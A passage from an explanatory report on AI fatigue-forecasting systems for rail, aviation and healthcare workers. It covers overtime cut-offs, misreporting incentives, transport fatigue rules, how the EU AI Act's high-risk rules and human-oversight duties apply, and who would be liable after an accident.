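| Overtime stopped for | Workers affected | Affected without high fatigue | Fatigued workers still doing overtime |
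|---|---|---|---|
| High tier only | 47 | 10 | 41 |
| Moderate and high tiers | 132 | 71 | 17 |

Under the broader rule, more than half of the workers who lost overtime pay would not have had high fatigue. These figures are probably optimistic, because Wang and Chen chose the cut-offs using the same employees.

The rule would soon make the data less reliable as well. The researchers identified fatigued workers through a questionnaire, and workers who knew they could lose overtime by answering honestly would have a reason to say they felt fine.

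Employers can remove much of this incentive by paying workers for the full shift when a forecast leads to relief. Including that pay in the cost of relief in section 4 raises the threshold slightly.

Separating names from data only partly protects workers. Wang and Chen received records without names, but company staff had linked the records, and the company kept the keys that could identify workers.

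### Fatigue rules in rail and aviation

Transport law makes employers responsible for fatigue, although the main rules don't require them to forecast errors. Britain's 2006 rail safety regulations require employers to do what is reasonably practicable to keep people off safety-critical work when they are so tired, or *liable to become* so tired, that they could significantly endanger themselves or others. A high-risk (red) forecast at 22:00 for a shift at 03:00 would be evidence that the worker was liable to become that tired.

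In 2022, the US Federal Railroad Administration adopted a rule requiring large freight railroads and many passenger railroads to have fatigue risk management programmes. This rule is separate from the agency's scientific test for fatigue models, which section 2 covers.

US passenger airlines and their pilots share responsibility for managing pilot fatigue under FAA rules in force since 2014. Pilots must report for duty rested, and airlines may not let them fly if they say they are too fatigued. An airline can exceed the standard limits on flying and duty time only under an FAA-approved fatigue risk management system that is at least as safe as those limits. In the EU, air traffic control providers must consult controllers about the rostering system.

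Other rules protect people who report problems. EU aviation employers generally can't penalise staff for an incident they report, except in cases such as wilful misconduct. US railroads can't punish workers for reporting a hazard in good faith. But a poor sleep score from a wristband is not a report, so these protections may not cover it. An employer that wants accurate data should promise in writing not to use the scores for discipline, ideally in an agreement with the union.

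### What the EU AI Act covers, and when

The EU's AI Act puts the strictest duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, including some kinds of worker management. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons |
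| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, including worker management |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in certain regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

In December 2026, the ban on emotion recognition applies but the high-risk duties do not yet. A private mine that installs a system before 2 December 2027 can avoid those duties until someone significantly changes the system's design. A public hospital must comply with them by August 2030 at the latest.

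One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had come out by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which was updated that month.

The high-risk category includes AI that employers use to make decisions about the terms of work, allocate tasks based on personal traits or behaviour, or monitor and evaluate performance. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude systems that employers use only for safety, but a fatigue monitor could become high-risk if the employer also used it to judge performance.

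Pay and hours are terms of work, and a decision made by a person still counts if that person relies significantly on the system. Moving a signaller's break within a shift would normally fall outside the category. Regularly cutting a tired worker's paid hours could fall inside it, but the employer might argue that the purpose was still safety, and the draft doesn't settle that case.

The European Commission gives a clearer example of a high-risk system, a scheduler that ranks workers by punctuality, ratings and how often they accept shifts, then gives the lowest-ranked workers less important and possibly fewer shifts. Such a scheduler wouldn't become a safety system just because it also used a fatigue score.

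Some systems on the high-risk list can be exempt if they do only minor or preparatory work. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), this exemption doesn't cover systems that profile individuals. A system that scores named workers would therefore probably have to meet the high-risk rules in full if an employer also used the scores for appraisals.

**Emotion recognition.** The Act treats fatigue as a physical state, so using a camera to detect drooping eyelids is not emotion recognition. An employer would need a genuine medical or safety reason to use a camera that labelled a controller angry or frustrated, because that is emotion recognition, and the system would still be high-risk.

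**Human oversight.** Vendors must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias.

The paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on vendors doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The criticism fits the evidence on workload and time pressure in section 7, because only the employer can give supervisors time to check, even if the vendor has warned them about automation bias.

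Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. *Recital 92*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, states that existing duties to consult workers still apply.

The next table applies these rules to systems from earlier sections, assuming employers in the EU used them. The classifications are inferences from the draft guidelines, not official decisions.

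| System | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Fatigue Science's alerts about named workers | Outside the high-risk category if only for safety; inside if the log feeds into appraisals |
| 2B-Alert caffeine plans | Outside, if only the worker sees them |
| Webcam prediction of controllers' errors (Xiong and colleagues) | Not emotion recognition unless it infers feelings; high-risk if used to evaluate controllers |
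| Suggested changes to nurses' shifts (Rollwagen and colleagues) | Possibly high-risk if they significantly change nurses' hours |
| Traffic complexity forecasts (Henderson and colleagues) | Outside worker management, because they assess traffic |

A basic fatigue model might not count as AI under the Act, which excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The original SAFTE equations could be excluded, but software that had learned to estimate sleep from wristband data probably would not be. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, would still apply to both. It gives extra protection to health data, which probably includes detailed sleep records. Regulators also doubt that employees can freely consent when their employer asks.

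### Who is liable

The AI Act doesn't determine who pays compensation after an accident. In England and the United States, an injured passenger would usually sue the employer, which is generally responsible for its staff's negligence at work. A court would ask whether the supervisor and the employer had taken reasonable care.

In 1947 the US judge Learned Hand proposed a test for negligence that closely resembles section 4's cost-loss rule. Under his test, failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. With section 4's stricter threshold, an hour of relief after a warning costs 1 unit and saves an average of 5.8. An employer that routinely ignored such warnings would therefore look negligent, even though about 97% of them would be false. Courts don't apply the formula mechanically, and a supervisor may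 have had a good reason to decline a particular warning.

The injured person usually also has to show that relief would more likely than not have prevented the accident. In section 4's example, relief prevents only 40% of errors, so the statistics alone would not prove this. But US rail workers who sue their own railroad need to show only that its negligence played some part in the injury.

Acting on a false warning is easier to defend if the supervisor checked it first. Suppose a false warning leads a supervisor to replace a rested signaller with a colleague who then makes a serious error. A court would probably care more about whether the supervisor had asked how the replacement had slept than about whether the forecast was wrong.

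The vendor could also be liable. A 2024 EU directive extends strict product liability to software, and is due to cover products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. The injured person would still have to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm. One missed error would not prove a defect if the vendor had disclosed that the system misses 30% of errors, but it might help the case if the vendor had promised that the system would catch them all.

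The response log in section 5 could be important evidence for either side. An entry such as "No qualified relief available" could protect the supervisor while exposing the managers who left the shift short-staffed. US rail rules keep some safety information out of lawsuits for damages, but only if the railroad collected it solely for its safety programme. A log that supervisors also use to run the shift might not qualify. A railroad's lawyers might therefore advise against keeping one, but without one the railroad couldn't tell whether its warnings were preventing errors.
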